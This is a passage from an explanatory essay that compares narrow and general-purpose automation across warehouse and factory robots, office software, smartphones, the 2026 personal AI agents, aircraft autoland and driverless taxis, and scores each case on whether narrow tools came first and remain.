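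### Robots that handle unfamiliar objects

Warehouses have more variety, since a retailer may stock thousands of products of different shapes and weights. Picking items from storage is the only one of Epoch AI's five industrial tasks to reach production deployment, the top step of the readiness scale used for housework. Amazon's Vulcan, a fixed arm, moves goods between storage compartments at close to human speed. It adjusts its grip for a book or a bag of sweets and calls a person when it can't handle an item. Boston Dynamics' Stretch unloads heavy boxes from containers, apparently faster than people, but an employee has to bring it to the right place first. Roboticists told Epoch AI that warehouse robots like these are more than 99% reliable.

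This is close to the warehouse work in Devol's patent, with the large improvement that nobody has to write a new program for each product. Vulcan's skill transfers well between objects but hardly at all between jobs, because it can barely move from its station and only picks and stows. Under the unit rule it is still a narrow tool, though much less rigid than a welding arm.

Sorting packages on a conveyor is two steps lower, at "validated in lab". Figure, the American humanoid maker, published an uncut one-hour video in which its robot turned packages so that a scanner could read their barcodes, and it spread out the soft ones. The company claimed 95% accuracy. The robot worked at about a quarter of an average worker's speed, and Figure did not test package types beyond those in the video.

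Assembly is harder. One research robot inserted four types of rigid connector with 100% success but took 27 seconds for each, and no one has tried using a robot to wire the inside of a whole PC. In the best furniture-building demonstration, a robot at the University of California, Berkeley, positioned one type of plank while a person drove all the screws. Physical Intelligence's robot has opened a lock with a key, but apparently only locks it had trained on. Epoch AI argues that ordinary purpose-built automation will outcompete a robot that has such a skill but can't transfer it to new cases.

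### One model for many tasks

Better software could reduce the cost of giving an arm a new job, even if the arm still does one job at a time. The best evidence on this is the Toyota Research Institute's comparison of a pretrained model with single-task models, which came up in the discussion of housework. For *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation*, the TRI LBM Team (2025) pretrained the model on about 1,700 hours of robot demonstrations, which covered more than 500 of the institute's own tasks, with public robot data added.

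For each test task, the team compared this model with one trained from scratch on that task alone. The team usually fine-tuned the general model first, training it further on the same task. The people running the real robots didn't know which model was in control, and they set the objects' starting positions to match a reference image. Each model made 50 attempts at each real task under each set of conditions.

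On 16 simulated tasks from its original training, the fine-tuned general model did clearly better on 3 and clearly worse on one. When the researchers changed the conditions, it did clearly better on 10 and again worse on one. Broad training therefore helped most when conditions differed from the demonstrations, which is also when a traditional factory robot is most likely to fail.

The general model also needed fewer demonstrations for new tasks. On difficult simulated tasks, it matched the single-task models with less than 30% of their data. On a real task, setting a breakfast table, it did better with 15% of the demonstrations than the single-task model did with all of them, and the single-task model never finished setting the table.

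Without fine-tuning, the general model did worse than the single-task models on familiar real-world tasks under normal conditions. The TRI team later found an error in how it had prepared the training data, which may have contributed. The team had deliberately chosen difficult tasks, aiming for success rates of around 50%, so the experiment is useful for ranking the methods but is little help in judging whether either is ready for a production line.

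In the cost table, controls, integration and programming account for roughly half of the $63,000 to $165,000 it might cost to change an arm's task. A model that learns from a fifth as many demonstrations would reduce that half, perhaps by a lot. A robot that copes with parts in slightly different positions might also need simpler fixtures. The gripper and commissioning would still cost about as much as before. The general platform seems to be getting cheaper to specialise, which could be an early stage of regrouping if the cost falls far enough.

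### Humanoids in car plants

Humanoid robots are meant to avoid more of these costs. A robot with hands and legs could, in principle, use the tools and workstations that a factory already has for people. BMW tested the Figure 02 humanoid at its plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina, where it loaded sheet-metal parts for welding. The company has since said it will deploy the newer Figure 03 (Edwards, 2026, *Humanoids won't scale on factory floors until costs drop*). The Chinese battery maker CATL uses humanoids to plug connectors into battery packs, and claims 99% reliability at human speed. Epoch AI considers this notable because the connectors are on flexible cables, which twist and sag.

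Each of these deployments does real factory work, but only one job. The robots' human shape makes them look general, much as a catalogue does for an arm. Evidence that they are general would be a plant that moves the same humanoid from connectors to packing without paying for a new project.

Edwards argues that price, more than intelligence, holds humanoids back. A high price could still be worth paying if the humanoid worked quickly and needed no fixtures or fencing, but speed is a problem. Epoch AI suggests that a slow robot can compensate by working 20 hours a day. In Figure's sorting demonstration, however, the robot worked at a quarter of a person's speed, so 20 hours of its work would equal five hours of a person's, less than one shift.

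The International Federation of Robotics says humanoids will have to match conventional automation on cycle times, energy use and maintenance costs. Armstrong called them "a million-dollar solution to a one-hundred-dollar problem" in a New York Times interview excerpted by MIT News, and thought they were unlikely to change the car industry. The figures are a joking exaggeration, but his argument is sound for car plants, where engineers already have cheap, specialised ways to do most of the repetitive lifting and welding.

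The case for single-task machines is weaker for firms that have never automated. Epoch AI presents the argument that factories have already divided their work between narrow machines and people who do the thinking, leaving few jobs for a more dexterous robot to take over. It also presents the opposing argument that a cheaper, more general robot could bring automation to small operations that can't justify a custom line. This could matter a great deal, because more than 90% of American manufacturers had no robots in 2022. The current humanoid projects at BMW and CATL don't test whether it would happen.

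### The score for factories

| Question | Answer |
| --- | --- |
| Who promised what, and by when? | Devol promised a "more or less general purpose machine" for repetitive work, with no date. |
| What first took over the work? | Cam-controlled machines, automatic machine tools and textile machines, followed by robot arms set up for one job each |
| How many promised tasks does the leading product cover? | Usually one per installation. Changing it is expensive, though newer software is reducing the amount of task-specific training. |
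| Who or what joins the pieces? | Integrators and the factory's own engineers |
| Did a general product later absorb the narrow ones? | No. Warehouse arms handle many more objects than before, but still do one kind of job. |

Factories score yes on "narrow first". Specialised machines were common before 1961, and the arms that followed them were narrow once installed.

They also score yes on "narrow still", but this answer depends more on the unit rule than the answer for housework did. Someone who counted arms could say that Devol was right and that factories now run 5 million general-purpose machines. He was right about an important part, since manufacturers build a standard arm in large numbers and customers put it to very different uses. The arm is a general platform, like the electric motor, and integrators build it into single-task installations much as appliance makers built the motor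 into appliances.

Even if we counted arms instead of installations, the answer might still be "yes", because the many manufacturers without robots still use presses, machine tools and packing machines. Those firms tend to be small, so they do less of the work than their number suggests, and nobody seems to have measured how many hours of factory labour each kind of machine replaces. The "yes" is therefore secure for what a factory can do with the installations it already owns, but less certain for the machines inside them.

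## Offices and personal computing: separate programs, smartphones and AI agents

Office workers, unlike most factory owners, got a machine that can switch tasks in seconds. They can use the same computer to write a letter, add up a budget and play a film. But the computer does this by running separate programs, most of which do one kind of work. This case therefore needs two scores, one for devices and one for programs.

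### The automated office

In June 1975 Business Week published an article on the office of the future. George Pake, who ran Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, told the magazine that in 1995 he would use a screen and keyboard on his desk to call up documents and get his mail. He wasn't sure how much printed paper he would still want, according to *The Office of the Future* (2008), a blog post that reproduces parts of the article. Another expert predicted that most record-handling would be electronic by 1990. The president of one equipment company expected IBM and Xerox to "dictate the future" through their marketing power, according to Business Insider's *40 Years Ago, This Is What People Thought*.

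The companies selling this vision wanted to connect all the office's machines. EDP Analyzer (1978), a newsletter for computer managers, defined the automated office as electronic equipment networked into an "integrated, multifunction, electronic office system". The Economist was more cautious that November. In an article that appears in *The office of the future is coming in dribs and drabs* (2015), it reported that the components existed but nobody had worked out how to link them. It also complained that salesmen demonstrated electronic calendars "as if diaries had never been invented", and suggested that many companies should consider a microfilm system instead of a computer.

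Pake's terminal would have been general, but the person at the desk would still have chosen every step. In 1987, Apple depicted a future computer with agency in the short film *Knowledge Navigator*. An on-screen assistant reads a professor his messages, lists his appointments, finds recent journal articles for a lecture and contacts a colleague. The film doesn't name a year, but viewers have worked out from dates in it that it is set in about 2011.

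### Word processors and personal computers

Before personal computers, the general-purpose agent in most offices was a secretary, who typed, filed, answered the phone and often made the coffee. In the early 1970s IBM promoted "word processing" as a way to divide up that job by moving typing from individual secretaries to specialists in a central department with better machines. By one estimate, typing and dictation took up only about a fifth of a secretary's time, which advocates saw as proof of inefficiency. The new departments often handled complicated work badly, and by 1975 an IBM executive admitted that the company had pushed the idea on firms it might not suit.

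The machines were more successful than the departments. IBM's first magnetic-tape typewriter, from 1964, recorded what the operator typed and could retype a corrected page at about 175 words a minute. In 1973 Vydec, a small company, introduced an $18,000 word processor that showed a full page on a screen. Wang Laboratories followed in 1976 with systems that secretaries could learn to use through menus. By 1982 more than two-thirds of American law firms had word processing systems.

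A word processor of the late 1970s had nearly the same parts as a personal computer, including a microprocessor, a screen and a floppy disk drive. The manufacturer had built a general computer into a product for one job. At first, this product was better for writing than a personal computer. The standard Apple II had no lowercase letters and could fit only 40 characters on a line. A comparison of 14 systems in late 1981 ranked three dedicated machines among the top four, although they cost between $6,000 and $16,000.

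Personal computers caught up by the mid-1980s, partly because software companies copied the dedicated machines. MultiMate, a popular program for the IBM PC, closely imitated Wang's screens and commands. Companies could get similar word processing for less money on a machine that also ran spreadsheets. Wang filed for bankruptcy in 1992, eight years after one analyst predicted that it would be the third-largest computer company by 1990.

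Xerox tried to sell the complete automated office earlier but failed. Its Star workstation, launched in 1981, combined documents, graphics, electronic mail and shared files, but it was slow and cost $16,595 per desk, excluding printers and servers. Most companies bought ordinary personal computers instead and added electronic mail and shared files during the 1990s. Pake's forecast for 1995 was therefore about right on what people could do at their desks, though Xerox gained much less from it than he must have hoped.

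Large companies had owned general-purpose computers since the 1950s, but an office worker could not give one a new task. Staff wrote figures on forms, a separate department punched them onto cards, and a pile of printouts came back. In the slide presentation *AI Eats the World*, Evans (2025) puts the number of applications in the mainframe era at one. Under the unit rule, a mainframe that only ran the payroll was a payroll machine to the people who used it, rather than a general-purpose one.

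### Separate programs and suites

The personal computer was a general-purpose device, but its work was divided among separate programs. VisiCalc, released in 1979, did calculations in a grid, while dBase kept records and WordPerfect produced documents. Each program automated part of a job, and the user moved information between them. For example, a clerk writing to customers with unpaid bills might look up the customers in the database, work out what they owed in the spreadsheet, and copy the totals into a letter.

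Software companies then began selling the programs together. In 1990 Microsoft combined Word, Excel and PowerPoint for Windows in a package called Office. By the end of the decade Office had displaced WordPerfect and the spreadsheet Lotus 1-2-3. Both had led their markets, but being good at one task did not protect them from a rival that sold acceptable programs for several.

A suite is more general than any of its programs, because its owner can write, calculate and prepare a presentation without buying anything else. This is some evidence of regrouping in software, but the programs inside stayed separate, and people still moved figures between them. Some packages do even less to combine the work. In early 2026 Apple began selling its professional video and music programs together with its word processor and spreadsheet, a combination that Evans (2026) found odd.

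### The smartphone

Devices outside the office provide the strongest evidence against the claim. When Steve Jobs introduced the iPhone in 2007, he announced a music player, a phone and an internet device before revealing that they were one product. The iPhone threatened sales of Apple's own music player, the iPod. Apple sold almost 55 million iPods in its 2008 financial year and discontinued the last model in 2022.

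Digital camera shipments fell even more steeply, from about 121 million in 2010 to about 8.5 million in 2024, according to the Japanese camera makers' association. Nearly all of that loss was in compact cameras, which went from about 109 million to under 2 million. Shipments of cameras with interchangeable lenses peaked later, at about 20 million in 2012, and were still 6.6 million in 2024. Phones almost completely replaced cameras for casual photography, but a smaller market remained among professionals and enthusiasts who want better pictures than a phone can take. Satellite navigation devices for cars also lost most of their customers to phones.

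In all three markets, narrow tools came first and sold in huge numbers. In 2005, portable devices would have passed this test on both halves of the claim, but within about ten years the second half was false for them.

### Norman's information appliances

Donald Norman, the cognitive psychologist whose comparison between motors and computers came up in the discussion of housework, had predicted the opposite. Norman (1998), who had worked at Apple and Hewlett-Packard, argued in *The Invisible Computer* that the personal computer was hard to use because it tried to do so much, and that no redesign would fix this. He thought the industry would have to start again with "information appliances", separate devices that each did one job well.

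In a 1999 review also titled *The Invisible Computer*, Edward Tenner listed some of the devices Norman had in mind: a home medical adviser, a weather and traffic display, a home financial centre, and a garden device that would monitor conditions and give the owner instructions. Tenner noted that other researchers were working on similar devices, but that Norman wanted them to replace ordinary computing instead of adding to it. This would require manufacturers to agree on a single standard for exchanging data, and Tenner doubted that they would.

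This was wrong as a forecast about devices. Personal computers are still on most office desks, and people mainly check the weather, the traffic and their bank balances on a phone. Some information appliances did succeed, such as e-readers, fitness trackers and video doorbells, but people use them alongside computers and phones, and many need a phone for setup.

Norman's complaint about complexity was more accurate than his forecast. People do like tools that do one thing, but a phone can provide them in software. An open banking app shows only banking, much as Norman's financial centre would have done. His comparison with motors was also imperfect, because a fan and a food mixer need motors in two places, possibly at the same time, whereas one screen can show a map and then a bank statement.

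### Hundreds of programs in one company

The number of programs kept growing after the devices merged. Apple's App Store opened in 2008 with about 500 apps and now has around two million. In companies, the growth came from software as a service (SaaS), programs that customers rent and use over the internet. Evans's slides give one application for the mainframe era, dozens for the PC era, and 400 to 500 for a typical large American company today. In an interview with Stratechery, a technology newsletter, he gave a range of 350 to 450.

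The figures come from Productiv and Okta, which sell software for managing other software, so their customers may well have more programs than most companies. The count also includes programs that hardly anyone opens. Still, only a very large error would change the conclusion.

Evans (2026), in *AI, tools and transformation*, adds that a large company also has hundreds of scripts, databases and automated workflows, and sometimes a single spreadsheet that a whole department depends on. Many companies don't know everything they are paying for. Their employees still do a lot of boring, repetitive work. Some of it is probably moving information from one program to another, the modern version of the clerk's job with the unpaid bills.

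### Evans's unbundling argument

In his 2023 essay, Evans expected companies to turn chatbots' general abilities into many separate products as well. One reason was that a new user facing an empty text box can ask for anything but may not know what to ask for, like someone looking at a blank spreadsheet. A user who does find a good prompt then has to remember it to use it again. Evans compared this to the typed commands that people had to memorise before computers had icons and menus. He thought users would eventually pay someone to turn the commands into buttons.

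He also thought that asking a question and getting an answer was a poor way to do many kinds of work. Someone using a spreadsheet or a photo editor can see the work take shape and change any part of it. A chatbot in 2023 returned a finished result, and a user who disliked it had to ask again and see what came back.

A company could solve both problems by putting a general model inside a program for, say, lawyers, with the right buttons and a sales team that understood law firms. People in the industry called the simplest of these products "thin wrappers". Evans accepted that a few buttons on top of someone else's model would be easy to copy, but pointed out that most software already depends on another company's technology. Snap, for example, stores its data on Google's servers, and people don't call it a Google wrapper. He predicted single-purpose interfaces only "in a lot of cases".

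Some of this is now out of date. AI agents can work on a file through many steps, and the user can open and edit it. The newest agents also depend less on the user to fill the empty box. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) says that its Muse agent "suggests ideas", and SpaceXAI's *Designing Grok Bot for a world of persistent agents* (2026) says that Grok Bot, SpaceX's rival agent, can start work without a prompt.

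In his newer essay, Evans addresses a stronger version of the opposing view, that companies might need far less software if anyone can ask a model to build a tool or just do the task. He thinks this idea appeals to people in Silicon Valley because they like building tools, whereas most people don't naturally think about how their jobs could be done differently. Ben Thompson (2026) takes the opposite position in *Apps, Agents, and Aggregation*, published the same month, arguing that apps were only ever a means to an end. He calls agents "the ultimate Aggregators", the biggest prize for companies because they would stand between customers and everyone else's services.

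The disagreement depends partly on who has to notice that a task could be automated. Evans's point is good if employees must notice this themselves and then describe the task. It is much weaker if an agent with access to an employee's email and calendar can spot a weekly chore and offer to take it over.

### Personal agents in 2026

Meta launched Muse in September 2026. According to Constantin's *Meta launches Muse, a personal AI agent* (2026), Muse can book, buy and negotiate for its user, and runs on a separate virtual machine for each person. *Meta Bets Its Future on Muse as Zuckerberg Pitches Personal Superintelligence* (2026) reports that people who connect it to their bank accounts and Google's office programs can also have it fill out forms and pay bills, at no charge.

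Three weeks later, OpenAI announced its own agents, called Dots. Each Dot has a computer in the cloud, which it uses to answer email or find and book tickets, according to Forlini (2026) in *Musk says Grok Bot's costs are 'unsustainably high'*. Capelouto (2026) reported in *OpenAI unveils its Muse competitor* that Dots also work with the office messaging services Slack and Microsoft Teams. In December OpenAI made Dots available to subscribers paying $20 a month, down from $100, according to Forlini (2026) in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*.

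These products are close to what Apple imagined in 1987. They can read a user's email and calendar and use the user's logins (Parvez, 2026, *OpenAI Dot vs. Meta Muse*), so one request can lead to work in several programs. For the tasks they finish reliably, they are general products under the unit rule and also general agents.

AI agents mostly operate existing software instead of replacing it. If a Dot books a flight, the airline's reservation system still finds the seat and issues the ticket. A household robot loading a dishwasher likewise relies on another machine, but an agent can more easily do without the software it uses. For example, it could write a short table itself without opening a spreadsheet.

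More than 500,000 people used Muse in its first week. After a month and a half, more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts, according to CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026). But Muse is free, and some of those people may have tried it only once. *Grok Bot is growing fast* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports 800,000 paid weekly users for Grok Bot, a smaller number but better evidence that people find an agent worth having. None of these figures measures how many tasks the agents complete without correction.

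Ordinary chatbots have many more users. Adam Fry, who runs ChatGPT's consumer business, told reporters in November that 250 million people a week use its voice mode, and OpenAI says that searches on ChatGPT now amount to a fifth of Google's. So many people are willing to bring varied questions to one general product, though each may not bring very many. In February, Evans wrote in *Benedict's Newsletter* (2026) that OpenAI had many users but "limited engagement and stickiness".

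Cost has been another limit. Musk called Grok Bot's running costs "unsustainably high relative to revenue", and Fry admitted that Dots needed a lot of computing power. OpenAI responded by sending easier tasks to smaller models, and in December it said its newer GPT-6.2 Sol model cost about a seventh as much as GPT-6 Astra on harder everyday tasks. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, expects Muse to earn more per user than the company's apps (Bell, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg says Meta is 'entering a new phase' with Muse*).

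Falling costs will help agents most with varied work. A payroll program makes the same calculations every month for almost nothing, and employers want consistent results. An agent would probably do best to run the payroll program and handle the exceptions itself, such as an employee whose bank details have changed.

Employees at SpaceXAI, the SpaceX division that makes Grok Bot, often run one bot as a "chief of staff" over others that specialise in email, expenses, recruiting or fixing software, according to a company announcement quoted in *Grok Bot* (Tsai, 2026). The purpose is to make sure that "you're not the middleman". The arrangement looks a little like a bundle, although under the unit rule the user has one general product. The specialists seem to differ mainly in their instructions and the accounts they can use, rather than in how they were built. The important change is that a bot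 now joins the pieces, which the clerk used to do.

### Specialised software companies

Share prices of software companies fell sharply in the first weeks of 2026. Many of these companies charge for each employee who uses a program, and investors worried that agents would reduce the number of users. The fall reflected investors' expectations and doesn't show that customers have left. In September, Evans was still describing companies with hundreds of programs.

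Some specialised companies may survive by becoming less specialised. In the Stratechery interview with Evans, Thompson argued that firms that each automated one business function would now have to expand into others, because AI makes it cheaper to write more software. OpenAI is also expanding. It launched more than 20 products at its September event, including a possible competitor to Google's office suite, according to *OpenAI unveils 'dots' to rival to Meta's Muse* (Forlini, 2026).

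In *notes on ai apps in 2026*, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz predicts that many organisations will buy products for their own field, such as Harvey for lawyers, while others will use general coding agents like Codex and Claude Code directly. The firm invests in AI software companies, so it has reasons to be optimistic about both groups.

Specialised programs have also started to appear inside chatbots. A standard that Anthropic and OpenAI wrote together, which came into use in January 2026, lets a program display its own charts, forms and buttons within a conversation. Slack, the design program Figma and several others supported it from the start. This fits Evans's view that people would still want buttons, and also Thompson's view, because the customer starts with the general product and the specialised company has to reach them through it.

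So far, Evans's forecast has been more accurate for companies than for individuals. Companies still buy specialised software, some of which contains a general model. Individuals still use general chatbots in enormous numbers, and millions are now trying general agents.

### The scores for devices and programs

| Question | Devices | Programs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who promised what, and by when? | Pake expected a general desktop terminal by 1995. | Apple's 1987 film showed a software assistant, apparently in about 2011. |
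| What first took over the work? | Typewriters, calculators and dedicated word processors, and later cameras and music players | Separate word processors, spreadsheets, databases and email programs |
| How many promised tasks does the leading product cover? | Nearly all | Suites cover the main kinds of document. Agents attempt most of the assistant's tasks, with unknown reliability. |
| Who or what joins the pieces? | The user, by switching between programs | Mostly office staff, and increasingly an agent |
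| Did a general product later absorb the narrow ones? | Yes, the personal computer and then the smartphone | Partly. Suites combined some programs, and agents now operate others. |

Devices started out narrow but did not stay that way. This is a clear case of regrouping, which happened first with desktop computers and then with smartphones.

Programs also score yes on "narrow first", since people had used word processors and spreadsheets for decades before a general assistant could do much with either. They score yes on "narrow still" too, because payroll, billing and banking systems do calculations every day that would otherwise take enormous numbers of clerks, and no chatbot yet replaces clerical labour on that scale. This second yes is less certain, because chatbots probably do more of the drafting and translating, which older software hardly automated, and nobody seems to have added up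 the hours of work that each kind of software saves.

The second score for programs could change much faster than the one for housework, because an agent can reach millions of people in weeks and nobody has to build a robot for each of them. The score would change if most office work began with a request to an agent that reliably finished the job, even if the payroll program, like the dishwasher, remained in use.

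## Aircraft and cars: automatic landing, driver assistance and driverless taxis

Airliners were landing themselves in the 1960s, more than fifty years before the public could hail a driverless taxi, even though most people find driving much easier to learn than flying. Two scientists explained part of the reason in the early 1970s, during an argument about whether AI research was worth funding.

### The automatic landing exchange

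In 1972 the British mathematician James Lighthill surveyed AI for the council that funded British science. The resulting *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973) concluded that the field's general methods had mostly disappointed. His example of ordinary engineering doing better was an automatic landing system made by the British firm Smiths, which used "classical control technology" and landed large aircraft more reliably than people did. Britain's Air Registration Board had certified it after demanding evidence of a failure rate below 1 in 10 million.

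An automatic landing system follows radio signals from the airport. One transmitter sends out two overlapping beams with different tones, one on each side of the runway's centre line. If the aircraft drifts to one side, its receiver picks up one tone more strongly, and the autopilot steers back until the two match. A second transmitter does the same for height, marking a slope of about three degrees down to the runway. Close to the ground, the system switches to measuring height with an altimeter that bounces radio waves off the surface, and the autopilot raises the nose for a gentle touchdown.

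Nobody could test ten million landings, so the evidence had to come largely from the design. Smiths' system for the Trident airliner had three channels doing the same job, and it disconnected any channel that disagreed with the other two. If each channel failed independently once in 10,000 landings, any given pair would fail together once in 100 million. There are three possible pairs, so the risk of losing two channels would be about 3 in 100 million, comfortably below the limit.

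These numbers are only an illustration, and the calculation leaves out hazards that none of the three channels detects. If a lorry has stopped on the runway, all three will continue the landing.

The American computer scientist John McCarthy, who had coined the term "artificial intelligence", agreed in *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"*, his reply to Lighthill, that nobody would use AI techniques for this job, because radio signals gave the aircraft's exact position and the runway was straight and "guaranteed clear of interfering objects". A system would need AI to land on an unprepared dirt strip without radio aids, because it would have to find the strip by sight, tell it apart from a road, and notice any cows, potholes or mud. McCarthy thought that driving a car in an uncontrolled environment was harder still, and that AI was not nearly ready for it.

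Both men were right about their own examples. Smiths had automated the pilot's control of the aircraft, while the airport provided the beams and its staff kept the runway clear. This is practical for an airport because it has only a few runways and every landing uses one of them. In the 1950s, General Motors and the electronics company RCA tried something similar with cars that followed a cable under the road. But a cable cannot keep pedestrians away, and a country would have to equip far more miles of road than runway.

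Later aircraft fit McCarthy's distinction fairly well. In tests that ended in 2020, an Airbus A350 took off and landed using cameras and image-recognition software instead of the airport's radio beams, though still on ordinary runways. For ground vehicles, the closest equivalent to a runway may be a mine, where the owner controls who enters. Epoch AI reports that Caterpillar and Komatsu have deployed thousands of autonomous trucks that operate in remote mining areas with very little human oversight.

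### Cockpit automation

Automatic landing is one of many separate devices in an airliner's cockpit.

| Device | What it takes over | What it leaves to the pilots |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Autopilot | Holding a height and heading, or following a route | Choosing the mode and checking the result |
| Autothrottle | Adjusting engine power to hold a speed | Choosing when to use it |
| Flight management system | Calculating the route, fuel and best speeds | Entering the plan and changing it when controllers ask |
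| Automatic landing | The approach and touchdown on suitable runways | Lowering the wheels and flaps, and deciding whether to land |
| Terrain and collision warnings | Detecting a mountain or another aircraft ahead | Usually, flying the escape manoeuvre |
| Autobrake | Slowing down after touchdown | Steering to the gate |

These tools have replaced whole jobs. A long-distance airliner of the 1950s might carry a navigator, a radio operator and a flight engineer as well as two pilots. By the 1980s, new airliners needed only the two pilots. Pilots still make most landings by hand, partly to stay in practice, and they talk to controllers, deal with faults and decide where to go if weather closes an airport.

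Pilots also have to take over when a device stops working, sometimes with little warning. In 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors of an Air France flight over the Atlantic, and the autopilot switched itself off. The crew misread the situation and stalled the aircraft, and all 228 people on board died. Each device had a limited job, and the pilots had to work out what was happening to the whole aircraft.

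A few newer systems cover more of the flight. After a passenger presses one button, Garmin's Autoland can choose an airport, fly there, broadcast the plan by radio, land and stop the engine. American regulators first certified it in 2020, for a small aircraft. It is meant for emergencies such as a pilot falling unconscious, so pilots don't use it on ordinary flights.

### DARPA's promise of 1983

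In October 1983 the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the American military, published a plan for machine intelligence called Strategic Computing. The agency proposed to spend about $600 million over five years. The plan included an autonomous land vehicle for the Army, a Pilot's Associate for the Air Force and a system to help the Navy manage battles.

DARPA scheduled demonstrations of the land vehicle for the rest of the decade. It was supposed to follow an empty road at first and later find its own way across open country. The contractor, Martin Marietta, fitted an eight-wheeled vehicle with a video camera, a laser scanner and a lot of computing equipment. In May 1985 it followed a road for about a kilometre at 3 km/h, slower than most people walk.

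Later road tests were several times faster. In 1987 the vehicle crossed about 600 metres of rough ground, again at about 3 km/h. But shadows and changing light could cause errors in its software, which picked out the road from colours and edges in the video. DARPA wound down the project soon afterwards without giving the Army a vehicle it could use.

The Pilot's Associate was meant to help a fighter pilot much as a second crew member would. It was a group of expert systems, programs that apply rules collected from human specialists. One monitored the aircraft, another assessed threats, and others planned tactics and the route. Software was to connect them, making the whole system closer to a general product than the devices in an airliner are. Lockheed had a version running in a simulator by the early 1990s, but the Air Force never put it into service.

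DARPA had therefore missed both goals when Strategic Computing ended in 1993, after spending about $1 billion. The land vehicle was still a useful start, because DARPA kept funding university research on driverless vehicles, and some of those universities later produced engineers for the taxi companies.

### Driver assistance

Car owners got automation one function at a time. Chrysler sold cruise control in 1958, Mercedes-Benz offered electronic anti-lock brakes in 1978, and a version of the Toyota Prius could steer itself into a parking space in 2003. Radar later let cruise control keep a safe distance from the car in front, and cameras let cars stay in their lane. Since July 2024 the European Union has required automatic emergency braking and emergency lane keeping in all new cars.

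The engineering association SAE International grades driving automation from 0 to 5. Emergency braking alone is Level 0, since it acts only for a moment. Level 1 is continuous help with either steering or speed. Level 2 is help with both, but the driver has to watch the road. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), describes the higher levels. At Level 3 the car drives itself in specified conditions, but a person must be ready to take over when asked. A Level 4 car needs no supervision under certain conditions, and a Level 5 car, which does not exist yet, would need none anywhere.

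A Level 2 system gives the driver the new job of watching a machine that usually works. IIHS warns that this monotony can wear down people's attention and that many drivers trust the systems too much. An assistance function can therefore become harder to supervise as it improves, because the driver sees fewer mistakes. This means carmakers may not be able to move up the levels just by adding functions.

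In about 2013, Google lent employees cars that could drive themselves on motorways. The employees had promised to stay alert, but cameras recorded some of them using their phones and putting on make-up, and one fell asleep. Google stopped developing the driver-assistance product and concentrated on cars that would not need a driver.

### Where driverless taxis came from

Google's project, which became Waymo, began in 2009 with engineers from DARPA's Grand Challenges, a series of races for vehicles designed to run without a driver. It did not grow out of driver assistance. In the first race, in 2004, no vehicle got further than about 12 km along a desert course of more than 200 km. Five finished the 2005 course, and in 2007 six finished a course with traffic and junctions.

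Before Waymo can carry passengers in a new area, it makes a detailed map of the roads, including lanes, kerbs and traffic signals. The car works out its position by comparing the map with what its cameras, radar and laser scanners detect. Its software then identifies other road users, predicts where they might go, and chooses a path and speed, repeating all this many times a second.

The map does part of what the radio beams do for an aircraft. But nobody guarantees that the road is clear, so the car needs software that can recognise a cyclist or a fallen branch. That software relies heavily on machine learning, as McCarthy's argument would suggest.

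Tesla is also trying to develop driverless taxis, starting from driver assistance. It sold a Level 2 system to ordinary drivers for years, collected data from their cars, and used a version of the software when it opened a small taxi service in Austin in June 2025. At first, a Tesla employee rode in the passenger seat. So driver assistance may still develop into driverless taxis, although the service with the most driverless rides in the United States came from a separate project.

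### The taxis in use

Waymo opened its driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020. Weekly rides grew from 10,000 in May 2023 to 250,000 in April 2025, according to eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good*. Hong (2026), in *Waymo's backers valued it at $126 billion*, reports more than 400,000 for February 2026. That was short of the million that eWeek had suggested was possible by early 2026 if growth continued at the same rate.

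The service has kept growing, though unevenly. In September 2026 it provided about 357,000 rides a week in California alone, 50% more than a year earlier (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*). In October Waymo was operating roughly 4,000 cars in 15 American cities. It reportedly plans to have 20,000 cars by the end of 2027 (Stumpf, 2026, *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*).

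Waymo's profitability is unclear. The Alphabet division that includes it lost $2.05 billion on revenue of $372 million in the third quarter of 2026, but Hong points out that the division contains other businesses. Waymo drove nearly half of its California miles that quarter without a passenger. Hubbard suggests that the fleet may have grown faster than demand, or that Waymo was using cars to prepare for new areas.

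General Motors stopped funding the robotaxis of Cruise, a Waymo rival, in December 2024, a little over a year after one of them dragged a pedestrian along a San Francisco street. Amazon's Zoox has launched in Las Vegas with a vehicle that has no steering wheel. In China, Baidu reported more than 250,000 driverless rides a week in October 2025, a scale similar to Waymo's.

### Crash rates

Waymo publishes its own comparison with human drivers, covering 271.3 million driverless miles up to June 2026. The table gives crashes per million miles.

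| Type of crash | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% lower |
| Airbag opened in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% lower |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% lower |

The human figures come from police records for the same cities. Waymo adjusts them because its cars spend more time in some districts than others, and it raises the human injury figure to allow for unreported crashes. Without that increase, the human injury figure would be about a third lower, but still several times Waymo's rate.

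IIHS, which American insurers fund, made its own comparison of Waymo and human drivers for 2021 to 2024. The researchers first removed duplicate crash reports. Companies had to report even minor contacts that most drivers would never mention to the police, so the researchers counted only the crashes they judged an ordinary person would have reported. Over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo had 68% fewer of these crashes than human drivers and 81% fewer injury crashes. The injury figure is very close to Waymo's own, despite the different methods.

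The advantage varied by city. Waymo's overall crash rate was 76% lower in Phoenix, 35% lower in San Francisco and 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small. The Waymo comparison depends on mileage that the company supplies voluntarily, and IIHS could not calculate rates for other companies because they do not publish their driverless mileage.

There is less evidence about the worst crashes. The serious-injury result is based on about 3 Waymo crashes, compared with about 58 expected from the benchmark. The United States has slightly more than one road death per 100 million miles driven. Even at that rate, there might be only about three deaths over Waymo's total distance, too few to establish a separate death rate with much confidence.

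### What the taxis cannot do

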